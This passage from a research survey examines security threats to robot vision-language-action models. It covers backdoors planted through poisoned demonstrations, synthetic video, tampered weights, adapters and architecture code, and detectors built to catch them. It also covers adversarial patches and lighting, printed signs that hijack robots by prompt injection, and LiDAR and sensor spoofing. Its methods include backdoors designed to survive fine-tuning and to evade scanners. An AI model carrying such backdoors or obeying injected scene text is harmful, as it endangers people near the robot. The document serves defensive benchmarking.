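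A shared benchmark would need to fix the number of poisoned demonstrations and how they are spread across tasks, as well as the poisoning rate. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a 2% rate placed one poisoned demonstration in each task, and GoBA reached its goal in 67% of trials. At 1%, only half the tasks contained a poisoned demonstration, the backdoor worked only in those tasks, and the success rate fell to 23%. The benchmark would also need a common set of triggers that includes words, objects and starting positions, because a defence that inspects images cannot detect an unusual starting joint angle.

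### Poisoned driving trajectories

Driving models learn partly from recorded trajectories, which show each vehicle's position over time, and use them to predict where nearby cars will go next. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues describe work in which poisoned trajectories bias these predictions while still looking like realistic traffic. The poisoning is difficult to spot by inspection because a small change to one car's path may look like ordinary driving, whereas a reviewer can see when a robot arm has picked up the wrong box.

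Liu and colleagues argue that a world model could learn false rules from poisoned data, for example that a hazardous lane change carries little risk. A car using that model might then choose the manoeuvre even if its sensors worked perfectly. But the evidence they cite comes from trajectory-prediction models, so they are inferring that a biased prediction would lead a world-model planner to make a dangerous choice. AttackVLA cannot test this inference because all its tasks involve robot arms.

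### Contaminated synthetic data

Recording demonstrations is expensive, so some developers now generate them. A video generator takes a starting image and a description such as "put the pan on the stove" and produces a video of a robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then infers the robot's actions from the changes between images. The video and inferred actions can go into a VLA's training set alongside real demonstrations.

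A compromised video generator could spread one attack to many robots. Liu and colleagues warn that a single poisoned model could produce large numbers of poisoned demonstrations and contaminate VLAs whose developers never saw the attacker's original data. They cite backdoors and other attacks that change what video generators produce. Those results concern only the videos, and it would take several more steps for an altered video to make a robot dangerous.

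*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole chain. In its scenario, the generator is sound, but a company that sells robot recordings makes small changes to the images. The recordings show safe behaviour and would train a safe robot if a developer used them directly. The harm appears only when the developer uses a generator to make more data from them.

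The team tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public video generator from NVIDIA, after further training it on LIBERO. They used nine objects that are dangerous in the wrong place, such as a fork on a plate that is about to go in the microwave, and checked 20 videos by hand for each object and setting. With vague instructions and an unfamiliar camera angle, 42% of the videos on average showed the dangerous act. With specific instructions and a familiar angle, about 4% did. With unaltered images, the act appeared in at most about 1% of videos. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by writing precise instructions, but the seller chooses the objects and the camera angle.

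Rathbun and colleagues did not train a VLA on these videos. The generated robots sometimes grasped objects in impossible ways, objects appeared from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model failed on the new scenes. The evidence for VLAs therefore shows that dangerous videos can be generated, but not that training on them makes a robot dangerous.

They did carry out the full attack in a much simpler setting, where a policy learned a simulated task with a single wall by trial and error inside a world model. The attacker altered 5% of the starting images so that the world model's predictions broke down unless the policy chose one particular action. The trained policy then favoured that action whenever it saw the trigger, and otherwise did its task as well as a policy trained on clean data. This shows that corrupted predictions can plant a backdoor in another model, although the experiment involved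 neither a VLA nor a physical robot. *TrojanWorld* (2026) instead puts the backdoor in the world model that an agent uses to make decisions, so no second model has to learn from contaminated data.

No reusable benchmark yet traces contaminated synthetic data from the generator to the behavior of a VLA trained on it. Such a benchmark would mix a fixed share of output from a generator known to be compromised with real demonstrations, train several VLAs on the mixture, and measure their behavior with and without the trigger. It should also let developers filter the videos before training, as they would in practice. Current filters may not help much. Rathbun and colleagues found that Cosmos's own guardrail and an automatic check of each video against its instruction were unreliable or completely ineffective when applied without modification.

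## Tampered model files

Robotics teams often download a VLA that someone else trained, fine-tune it on their own demonstrations and check that it does their tasks. A backdoor in the downloaded file can survive the fine-tuning and go unnoticed in the check. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted one in OpenVLA with an attack called INFUSE, then fine-tuned the model on clean data as a customer would. The model completed 95.0% of its simulated tasks, against 96.4% for an untampered model, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. When the trigger object was in view, it completed about 3%.

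In this scenario, the customer has clean data and trains correctly, but the model they received already contained a backdoor. Inspecting the demonstrations, which can catch some poisoned recordings, does not help find a backdoor that came with the model.

### What an attacker can change

The most obvious target for tampering is the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can spot a backdoor by reading these numbers, and the tampered file has the same format and size as a clean one.

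An attacker can tamper with an adapter instead of a full model. LoRA, a common type of adapter, holds a compact set of changes to a base model's weights, so a team might combine a base model from a reputable developer with an adapter from a stranger. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) identifies compromised LoRA files on open platforms as one route to a backdoored VLA. One version of the paper's attack confines the backdoor to neurons that normal tasks hardly use, which leaves normal performance intact.

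Attackers can also tamper with the architecture, the code that defines how the model computes. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added code that shifts a VLM's internal representation when a trigger word appears and otherwise does nothing. With the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused harmless questions in 100% of trials and LLaVA-1.5 in at least 98.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves this backdoor unchanged because the trigger detector has no trainable parameters. A scan of the learned weights could also miss it, so they propose auditing the code that comes with a model. They tested VLMs and image generators, not robots, but many robot planners are VLMs.

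A robot with a world model may also rely on a learned reward or cost model, which scores how useful or dangerous each predicted future is. Liu and colleagues list reward and cost poisoning among the threats at the training stage. Suppose a planner picks the path with the highest reward minus cost. A short path past a child has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, for a total of 2, while a longer path has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, for a total of 6, so the planner chooses the longer path. If a tampered cost model lowers the short path's cost to 1, that path's total rises to 9, and the planner chooses it instead.

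The world model's predictions are correct in this example, so a scan of it would find nothing. A tester would have to give the cost model the same trajectories with and without possible triggers and compare the scores. Fine-tuning could also spread the flaw, since a clean policy trained against a tampered reward model would learn it.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

INFUSE puts a backdoor in the parts of a VLA that fine-tuning changes least. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that the parts of OpenVLA that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the parts that read joint positions and output actions. A backdoor in the stable parts is therefore likely to remain. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 95.3% of cases when the backdoor was in the stable parts, compared with 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model and 10.8% when it was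 in the parts that change most.

They planted the simulated backdoors while training base models on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on clean data from the four smaller LIBERO sets, and SpatialVLA on Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings. The table gives average attack success after this fine-tuning, scored by BadVLA's rule.

| Model | Test tasks | BadVLA | INFUSE |
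|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Four LIBERO sets | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5 | Four LIBERO sets | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA | Four simulated tasks in SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA | Three tasks on a real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The paper's chart shows the success rates of BadVLA and two simpler attacks dropping sharply after fine-tuning, while INFUSE's stays high. BadVLA's own paper reported a success rate of 96–98% on OpenVLA, so clean fine-tuning seems to remove much of an ordinary backdoor but very little of one designed to survive it.

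The real-robot figure of 79.8% reflects a drop in INFUSE's task completion from 28% without the trigger to 5% with it. Even the untampered model completed only 29% of the physical tasks, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Because the scoring rule counts any failure, these results also do not show whether a robot would still carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

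Whether a backdoor persists also depends on how the customer trains the model. BackdoorVLA's success fell in very long training runs, but the main text on INFUSE does not give the number of clean fine-tuning steps. A standard persistence test would fix the data, learning rate, number of steps and choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning, and would measure the backdoor at several points during training. It should also include a run that deliberately changes the stable parts of the model, as an informed defender would try to.

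### Catching the trigger while the robot runs

Most published VLA defences monitor the model's internal signals to detect when a backdoor activates, rather than inspecting the file before use. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents one such defence, which needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean runs.

TrustVLA calculates how uncertain the model is about each patch of the image at each layer. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied, a trigger made this uncertainty nearly uniform across the scene. When the pattern of uncertainty leaves its normal range, TrustVLA covers small areas of the image, up to about 6% of it, to find one whose removal restores the normal pattern. It then fills in that area from its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If no such area exists, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

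The main tests ran OpenVLA on the four LIBERO sets, 500 times per set with the trigger and 500 times without it. TrustVLA cut the average success rate of the BadVLA attack from 100% to 7.0% and that of the INFUSE attack from 100% to 2.2%. Compressing the images or adding noise had no effect on either attack.

Detecting a trigger is easier than recovering from it. On LIBERO-10, TrustVLA detected BadVLA's trigger in every run, but the robot then completed 84.0% of its tasks, compared with 92.8% when no trigger was present. On a real arm running π0.5, the trigger reduced success to 1 run in 30 on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 in 30 for moving strawberries to a bowl and 24 in 30 for stacking blocks.

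*TMT* checks both the model's representation of its inputs and how that representation changes from layer to layer. Its main tests are harder in one respect, because the detector learned from three LIBERO-10 tasks and then monitored the others. It matched or beat ten other methods, including TrustVLA, on all three backdoors. The table shows each detector's results as reported in its own paper.

| Detector | Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms |
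|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | BadVLA | 99.5% | 0% |
| TrustVLA | INFUSE | 100% | 0% |
| TMT | BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% |
| TMT | GoBA | 83% | 8.6% |
| TMT | DropVLA | 74% | 0% |

TMT's figures for new tasks depend on the detector having already caught an attack on a familiar task. That attack is used to tune the layer check, which accounts for most of the detection of GoBA and DropVLA on new tasks. A robot that first meets its trigger during a new task would have no earlier detection to use for tuning.

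*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor by training the model to act in triggered scenes as it does in clean ones. This raised success with the trigger present to 92–95% or slightly more, but it requires matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the defender must already be able to reproduce the trigger.

The false-alarm rates in the table come from backdoored models running without a trigger. They measure how often a detector interrupts normal work, but not how often it would flag a clean model, which someone downloading a model would want to know.

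The same defence can get very different results in different papers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested a repair that resets 20% of a model's modules, and INFUSE still succeeded in 90.4% of cases. Fu and colleagues tested a repair with the same name and the same 20% setting, and INFUSE's success rate fell to 60.1%, ranging from 21% on one LIBERO set to 99% on another. Applying BadVLA's scoring rule to the second result gives about 58%, so the slight difference between the papers' scoring rules does not explain the gap. Shared model files would let other researchers find the cause.

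### Backdoors designed to avoid these tests

Fu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its internal signals close to normal. TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test covered one attack on one LIBERO set at two settings. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA is robust against adaptive attackers in general or against non-visual triggers.

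Some of Syeda and Elmahallawy's backdoors activate only when several conditions hold together, such as a certain arm position and a certain phrase in the instruction. Another phrase switches the backdoor off, even if the physical trigger is still present. A tester who varied only the camera image, or tried each possible trigger separately, could easily conclude that the model was clean.

One of these backdoors uses no visual trigger. Syeda and Elmahallawy point out that it is outside the scope of defences that look for suspicious parts of an image, such as *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which is meant to erase backdoors by reconstructing the model's visual tokens. They did not test TrustVLA, but its method of covering image areas has the same limitation.

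Some detectors caught their backdoors. On SmolVLA, a check for unusual actions flagged 1–18% of triggered inputs for the two variants with an off switch, compared with 96–98% for an earlier backdoor, but a test that compared the overall distribution of actions with and without the trigger caught both variants. On OpenVLA, that comparison failed, but a test that repeated a triggered input caught the backdoors on three of the four LIBERO sets. Both tests need an input that contains the trigger, which someone checking a new download would not have. The demonstration on a physical arm was scripted and did not use a backdoored model.

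A fair test of a VLA defence would therefore combine triggers in the image, the instruction and the arm's position, and vary the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

### What a collection of model files would measure

Researchers need a set of clean and tampered checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) to evaluate a scanner that inspects models before use. The scanner's developers should not see these test models in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags, and the miss rate is the share of tampered models that it passes. Each model counts only once in these rates, so running one model thousands of times cannot establish either.

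Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, found no public dataset for testing such scanners on large VLMs, so they built one. It contains 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones, made by fine-tuning LLaVA and Otter with LoRA. Each clean model was trained with the same settings as a backdoored one, and only the data differs. Without this pairing, a scanner could score well just by detecting that a model had been fine-tuned.

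EntropyScan shows a suspect model 200 ordinary images and measures how the first layer of its language model spreads attention over them. It then compares the result with that of the official base model, and this comparison takes about four seconds. It flagged none of the clean models and missed about 3% of the backdoored ones. Weak backdoors were harder to find. An attacker who trained against the scanner lowered the model's detection score from 0.906 to 0.813, just above the 0.8 needed to flag it, but the attacker's success rate also fell from 81% to 70%.

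Even if a scanner raises no false alarms on the corpus's 96 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If a website hosts 10,000 robot adapters, 10 of them tampered, a scanner with a 3% false-alarm rate and a 3% miss rate would probably catch all or nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag about 300 clean ones.

EntropyScan also needs a trustworthy base model for comparison, so it suits checking a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model but not INFUSE's scenario, in which the base model itself is compromised. Since all its test models came from LoRA training, it is close to an adapter audit for VLMs. An equivalent suite for robots would supply many clean and tampered adapters for the same VLA and test each one both as a separate file and after merging with the base model.

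### The TrojAI collections

A public corpus already exists for simpler control policies. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began work on detecting backdoored models in 2020. Its test data include NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The October 2024 round consists of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in Safety Gymnasium, and a known percentage of them contain a backdoor. Two 2023 rounds cover agents that navigate a grid world with lava, one with a standard layout and the other with a randomised one.

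These releases qualify Liu and colleagues' finding that the training stage has no reusable benchmark. But each agent works in one simulated environment and is far simpler than a VLA that follows instructions. There appears to be no public corpus of clean and tampered VLAs, and the VLA studies described above mostly made or reproduced their own backdoored models.

Detection methods that succeed on the simpler agents may not work on VLAs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways to scan a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It did better as models grew, but it takes much more computation. With a VLA, the search might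 have to cover images, phrases and arm positions together. Methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, and nobody in the programme found a reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model.

TrojAI also found that models can develop "natural" trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses learned by accident from ordinary data. A robot might learn to release its grip whenever it sees a red tray, because every tray in its training data was red and marked the end of a task. If this model is labeled clean in a corpus, a scanner that flags it will be marked as raising a false alarm, even though the weakness is real. To avoid this, corpus builders would also need to check the models they label clean for natural trojans.

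### Whether to release tampered robot models

Researchers differ in how much they publish. TrojAI released its datasets and ran a public leaderboard to attract outside researchers. Reese and colleagues say that participation fell short of their hopes, but that researchers around the world used the data to develop new methods. Briglia and colleagues published their attack method but kept the backdoored checkpoint in a private repository. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could help someone design a stealthier backdoor, but plan to release their code because they expect defenders to benefit more.

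The risk of publishing a tampered robot model is partly physical, because someone could upload a copy under another name and a customer could install it on a real arm. Attackers could also use a public set of tampered models to practise evading scanners. But keeping every model private makes it hard to check claims about a defence, as the conflicting results for INFUSE show. A reasonable compromise would be to publish models whose backdoors do something harmless, such as stopping the arm in simulation, along with their triggers and file fingerprints. An independent evaluator could keep a second set private and run submitted scanners on it.

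## Altered scenes and spoofed sensors

Even if a robot's training data is clean and its model has not been tampered with, an attacker can mislead it by changing how the scene looks, placing text that the model treats as a command, or feeding a sensor a false signal. Suppose the kitchen robot is reaching for a mug. A patterned sticker on the counter might make it misjudge where the mug is, a note on the cupboard that reads "put the mug in the bin" might make it do so, and a laser might make its LiDAR detect an obstacle that is not there.

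These attacks need different defences. The sticker exploits a weakness in how the model interprets an accurate image. The note is a prompt injection, so a sharper camera would not help. The laser corrupts the measurement before any model receives it.

### Lighting and object positions

An early test of VLAs, *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), blurred the camera image, added noise, changed the brightness, and inserted text and patches. The brightness test multiplied the whole image by a single factor between 0 and 2, whereas a real lamp lights some parts of a table more than others.

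The EVA-VLA benchmark, from Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, uses more realistic changes in the LIBERO simulator. It rotates objects, adds a light, or moves an ordinary picture such as a barcode around the tabletop. The brightness that the light adds at a point z is

L(z) = I · exp(−‖z − c‖² / 2σ²)

where c is the centre of the light, I its intensity and σ its spread. A search program tries a batch of settings, finds those that disrupt the robot most, and draws the next batch from settings like them. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. The program tries to maximise

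−Σ cos(a_clean, a_changed) + λ · fail

The cosine is 1 when the robot's action in the changed scene points the same way as in the original, and smaller when the directions differ. But a robot can take a different route and still finish its task, so the score includes a large bonus λ only when the task fails.

The table shows how often OpenVLA failed. The lighting averages are the means of the four task sets.

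| Scene | Average of four LIBERO sets | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| Objects rotated at random | 56% | 77% |
| Worst rotations found | 83% | 98% |
| Random lighting | 38% | 60% |
| Worst lighting found | 63% | 89% |

The random settings give a rough idea of what could happen by accident, and the search shows how much worse a deliberate attacker could make it. For rotated objects, random settings account for more than half of the added failures, so EVA-VLA measures ordinary fragility at least as much as security. Some of these failures may not be perception errors, because the benchmark allows any orientation, and a cup on its side can be harder to pick up even for a robot that sees it perfectly.

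*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that an optimised spotlight cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 84.0% to 1.6% in simulation. Under EVA-VLA's worst lighting, the model's success rate on the same task set was 45%, from almost the same baseline. A model that passes one lighting test may therefore fail another that uses a different kind of light or searches more thoroughly for harmful lighting.

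Liu and colleagues found that training on the worst cases made the models in EVA-VLA more robust, but such training may also make models worse in other ways. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* warns in its subtitle that robustness to illumination can leave VLAs "blind to color", which would matter if a robot were told to fetch the red mug and leave the blue one.

### Printed patches

An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern computed to make a model fail. If x is the camera image, δ the patch and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, the robot receives

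x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Unlike a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, a patch can be printed and left on a table.

Attackers usually compute a patch on a model they own and hope that it works on the victim's. Most earlier patches for VLAs, including those in AttackVLA, try to push the model's actions away from the correct ones, and they tend to overfit to one model's action format. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead targets how a VLA finds its own arm in the image. It argues that a VLA must do this before it can plan a movement, so models with different action formats may share this step. The patch suppresses the model's internal response to the real arm and resembles an arm itself, so the model plans from the wrong starting point.

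The patches were computed from real robot recordings with one version of OpenVLA, then added to the camera images of 12 models running in simulation, four from each of three model families. Each patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives the average failure rate for each family.

| Victim family | No patch | Picture of a robot arm | Best earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
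| UniVLA | 5% | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| CronusVLA | 8% | 10% | 12% | 18% |

The overall average was 64%, but the effect varied widely between model families, and CronusVLA was only slightly affected. CronusVLA uses several frames to choose its actions, which might make it harder to mislead, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The plain picture of an arm, a useful control, did more damage on OpenVLA than the best earlier patch. This supports the idea that these models are sensitive to anything that looks like an arm.

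Unlike a patch in a simulator, which always appears as its designer intended, a printed patch looks different as distance, angle and lighting change. To account for this, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, optimise their patch over many random rotations, scales, viewpoints and light levels. The patch draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object. Their defence retrains only the part of the model that processes images, to keep attention on the relevant objects, and adds no delay when the robot runs.

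In LIBERO, this retraining reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under attack from 100% to 25.9%. Across 2,000 trials with physical robots, average success under severe patch attacks rose from 23.0% to 67.4%. The physical trials provide stronger evidence than simulation alone, and Yin and Zhang assume an attacker who can also compute patches against the defended model. The robots still failed in about a third of trials after retraining, although the patch may not have caused some of those failures.

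### Text that the robot obeys

Text in a scene can mislead a robot by acting as a false label, such as the word "juice" on a bottle of bleach, or as an instruction. *Safety in Embodied AI*, by Li and colleagues, describes a study by Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) of printed text that overrides a household robot's object recognition and then affects its plan and movements. Most other work concerns instructions.

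SHAWSHANK and CHAI test instructions that reach the robot through its surroundings. SHAWSHANK covers indirect environmental jailbreaks, in which text in the scene leads a robot to do something its safety training should prevent. CHAI covers command hijacking, in which a sign replaces the robot's assigned task, and includes tests in simulation and the real world. Steinberg and Gal (2026), also described by Li and colleagues, found the same weakness with sound. When they played short, plausible safety warnings to robots run by language models, the robots stopped working on their tasks.

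Liu and colleagues in Wuhan argue that a filter for malicious text cannot solve this problem, because "Turn left" is harmless and a delivery robot may need to follow it on a real road sign. The robot also needs a way to determine who may give it orders and which of its goals and safety rules a piece of text may change.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. In their scenario, the attacker knows the system's name and can place a sign, bag or poster in the robot's surroundings, but cannot access the model and does not know what the user will ask. They tested ten models on answering questions, planning tasks and navigating in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces.

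In most of these tests, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, with a high of 98%. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it succeeded 16–35% of the time, possibly because that model was worse at reading text in images. Weak reading is a poor defence, because a robot with this weakness would also miss genuine signs.

Ling and colleagues then used six of the models to navigate a small ground vehicle through an office, through a building and along an outdoor road. The attack succeeded in 80–98% of these tests, but the vehicle had to be fairly close to the sign and facing it. The table shows how success changed with distance and viewing angle.

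| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | Head-on | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 97% | 78% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |

The last column does not support Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint. At 60°, the attack succeeded up to 76% of the time in simulation, so a benchmark that used only simulation would have badly overstated the danger from signs seen at an angle. Distance offers less protection than the table suggests, because a vehicle driving towards a sign will eventually read it clearly, and a single reading may be enough for the attack to succeed.

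The scoring rule could also inflate the results. It counts an attack as successful if the model's output contains a target word from the sign, such as "stop". A model that wrote "the sign says stop, but I will continue" would count as hijacked. For a vehicle, scoring the movement would be better.

The most effective defence masked all text in the image, but this also removes the shop names and street signs that a navigating robot needs. Masking only suspicious keywords preserved more useful text but stopped fewer attacks, because the attack's instructions need not contain suspicious words.

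### RedPhys and input filters

The models in that study all date from 2024 or earlier. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 mostly newer ones, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The benchmark has 832 images with questions about driving, grasping, manipulation and four other areas, such as what a vehicle will do next or whether a robot has finished its task. Each image was subjected to 12 attacks, which gave 129,792 tests across the 13 models.

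The attacker cannot query the victim model or inspect its internals, and prepares each attack in advance with other models. RedPhys counts every wrong answer as a successful attack. The table shows the error rate on unaltered images and under seven of the 12 attacks.

| Attack | What it changes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.9% |
| PhysPatch | A limited region of the image | 33.0% |
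| ImageMix | Blends in a second image, with no optimisation | 44.8% |
| FOA-Attack | Faint changes across the image | 48.1% |
| FigStep | An extra image containing misleading text | 49.4% |
| AnyAttack | Faint changes, produced in a single step | 49.9% |
| Chain-of-Attack | Faint changes, optimised together with captions | 54.6% |
| PromptInject | Text added to the question | 64.8% |

PhysPatch is the closest of these attacks to something an attacker could print, and it had almost no effect. Its patch was designed without access to the target models and did not transfer to them. The VLA results show that patches can still be harmful. PromptInject was the most effective attack on 12 of the 13 models, but the attacker must control the question itself, which someone who can only put up a sign cannot do.

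Larger models were more accurate but not much safer. Between the 9-billion- and 122-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.9% to 72.8%, while PromptInject's score changed only from 63.7% to 64.3%. Extra training in physical reasoning did not protect models either. Cosmos-Reason2, which NVIDIA trained in physical reasoning, had the highest PromptInject score, at 76.8%.

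RedPhys also includes three defences that clean the input before the model receives it. PAD looks for patches and removes them, FreqPure filters out the fine image patterns that many perturbations rely on, and BlueSuffix cleans both image and text and adds a protective instruction. Lou and colleagues tested them on nine models and found that none gave general protection.

BlueSuffix reduced PromptInject's score from 65.6% to 43.9%, but the two filters that work only on images left it at about 65%. FreqPure lowered FOA-Attack's score from 48.1% to 42.4%, and BlueSuffix lowered it to 43.6%. None of the three helped much against FigStep, whose score rose slightly under BlueSuffix, from 49.1% to 50.8%. Cleaning the question does not remove instructions in an image, and an image filter designed for faint noise does not remove large, legible words.

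All these tests use still images and written answers, so RedPhys cannot show whether a robot that wrongly judged where to grasp a cup would drop it or correct itself in the next frame. Its scores for manipulation and driving were the highest of the seven areas, but the scores include ordinary mistakes, so harder questions may account for part of the difference.

### False sensor signals

Researchers have studied sensor spoofing much more in cars and drones than in robots run by VLAs. The Wuhan survey lists many sensor attacks, but Liu and colleagues put printed patches and altered pixels in the same category as false light, sound and LiDAR signals. Most of the VLA attacks in that category change what the camera sees. One exception is *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which examines physical sensor attacks on VLAs and ways to make the models more robust to them.

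A LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the pulse's round-trip time. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds therefore moves a point by 1.5 metres, and a false pulse that arrives at the right moment creates a point where there is no object. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Hallyburton and colleagues used LiDAR spoofing against eight widely used perception algorithms for vehicles. All eight failed, both those that relied on LiDAR alone and those that combined it with a camera.

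Attackers can also interfere with sensors that measure a robot's own position and motion. Satellite positioning receivers can lock on to fake signals. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, are sensitive to sound and electromagnetic interference. Jang and colleagues used remote electromagnetic interference to corrupt the link between a drone's inertial sensor and its flight controller, which made the system fail. Lim and colleagues jammed ultrasonic range sensors with powerful sound, which led to missed obstacles and unstable control.

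Li and colleagues list 30 defences against such attacks for motion and range sensors. Of these, 17 protect satellite positioning, six inertial sensors, three ultrasonic sensors, three radar and one driver-assistance cameras. None protects touch sensors, which a robot hand may need to tell whether it is holding something.

Some of these defences authenticate the signal. The European satellite system Galileo can attach cryptographic proof to its navigation messages, and a scheme called Chimera ties each transmission to a precise time slot, which stops an attacker from replaying a genuine signal. Ultrasonic sensors listen for their own echoes, so they have no trusted sender to authenticate. SoundFence protects them by varying the time between pulses unpredictably, so an attacker does not know when to send a false echo.

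Other defences compare independent sources of information, so an attacker has to falsify more than one. DeepSIM checks whether the ground-level view matches satellite imagery of the location the receiver reports. PADS compares satellite positioning with Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals. SDI checks inertial sensors for inconsistencies with other sensors, and CPD-MhIMU combines different types of inertial sensors.

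### When several sensors agree

Combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, can expose a false signal. Suppose a robot estimates the distance to a mug with both its camera and its LiDAR, and raises an alarm if

|d_camera − d_LiDAR| > τ

Let the tolerance τ be 5 cm, to allow for noise. The mug is 60 cm away. If an attacker makes only the LiDAR report 90 cm, its reading differs from the camera's estimate by 30 cm, and the robot stops. If the attacker also changes the camera's estimate to 88 cm, the difference is only 2 cm, and the robot accepts the reading although both sensors are wrong by about 30 cm.

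Separate tests of the camera and the LiDAR would not predict this result. The check might catch every attack in both tests, because only one sensor is spoofed at a time. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote helps when one sensor is spoofed, but if two are spoofed and agree, the robot will reject the accurate one.

Studies of vehicles show that such agreement between sensors is possible. According to Li and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2021) made 3D-printed objects that fooled the camera and LiDAR together and evaded every fusion-based detector they tested. A different team, Li et al. (2024), used one object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Neither attack needs a separate device for each sensor, because a single object's shape and surface affect all the sensors.

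An attacker can sometimes defeat sensor fusion by falsifying the data from only one sensor. In the frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues place false LiDAR points within a frustum, the wedge of space that appears in one part of a camera image. An ordinary camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so false points at the wrong distance can still line up with a real car in the image, making the two sensors' readings appear consistent.

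Sensors can also disagree because their data arrive at different times. In DejaVu (2025), the attacker only delays genuine data. Delaying LiDAR data by one frame reduced a standard 3D object detection score by 88.5%, and delaying camera data by three frames reduced an object tracking score by 73%. Testing either sensor alone would miss the problem because each data stream is correct apart from its timing.

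Wang and colleagues (2022) found that training a fusion model to resist attacks on one sensor could make it more vulnerable to attacks on another. They recommend training against attacks on several sensors together. A test of the first sensor alone would show an improvement even if the whole system had become less safe.

Software that reanalyzes the same data does not provide independent evidence. Lou and colleagues gave some of their models tools that zoom in on an image, detect objects or estimate depth. These tools sometimes helped, but one system, Visual Sketchpad, became up to 8 percentage points more vulnerable to certain attacks because its tools also worked from the altered image. A second camera, a LiDAR sensor or a touch sensor would give the robot a separate measurement to compare with the image.

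The table shows which sensors the main tests cover and how the attack reached them.

| Test | Sensors | Form of the attack | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-VLA | Camera | Simulated changes to the scene | Task failure |
| VLA-Hijack | Camera | Digital patch in a simulator | Task failure |
| VLAGuard | Camera | Simulated and printed patches | Task failure or success |
| Ling and colleagues | Camera | Simulated and physical signs | Words in the output |
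| RedPhys | Camera images | Digital changes to images and text | Wrong answers |
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | 3D-printed objects | Detection errors |
| Frustum attack | LiDAR, with or without a camera | Spoofed LiDAR points | Detection errors |
| DejaVu | Camera and LiDAR | Delayed digital data | Detection and tracking errors |

The tests that follow a robot's movements use only cameras, while most of the tests with several sensors measure only detection. The frustum attack and DejaVu were evaluated on recorded drives, in which the car follows the same path whatever the detector reports, so the results can't show whether the car would have braked, swerved or recovered in the next frame.

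### What a multi-sensor suite would need

Liu and colleagues list a multi-sensor suite as missing in their coverage table. Such a suite would need synchronised data from cameras, LiDAR, satellite positioning, inertial sensors and touch sensors. Every reading would need a timestamp from a common clock, because DejaVu shows that a delay of a single frame can matter.

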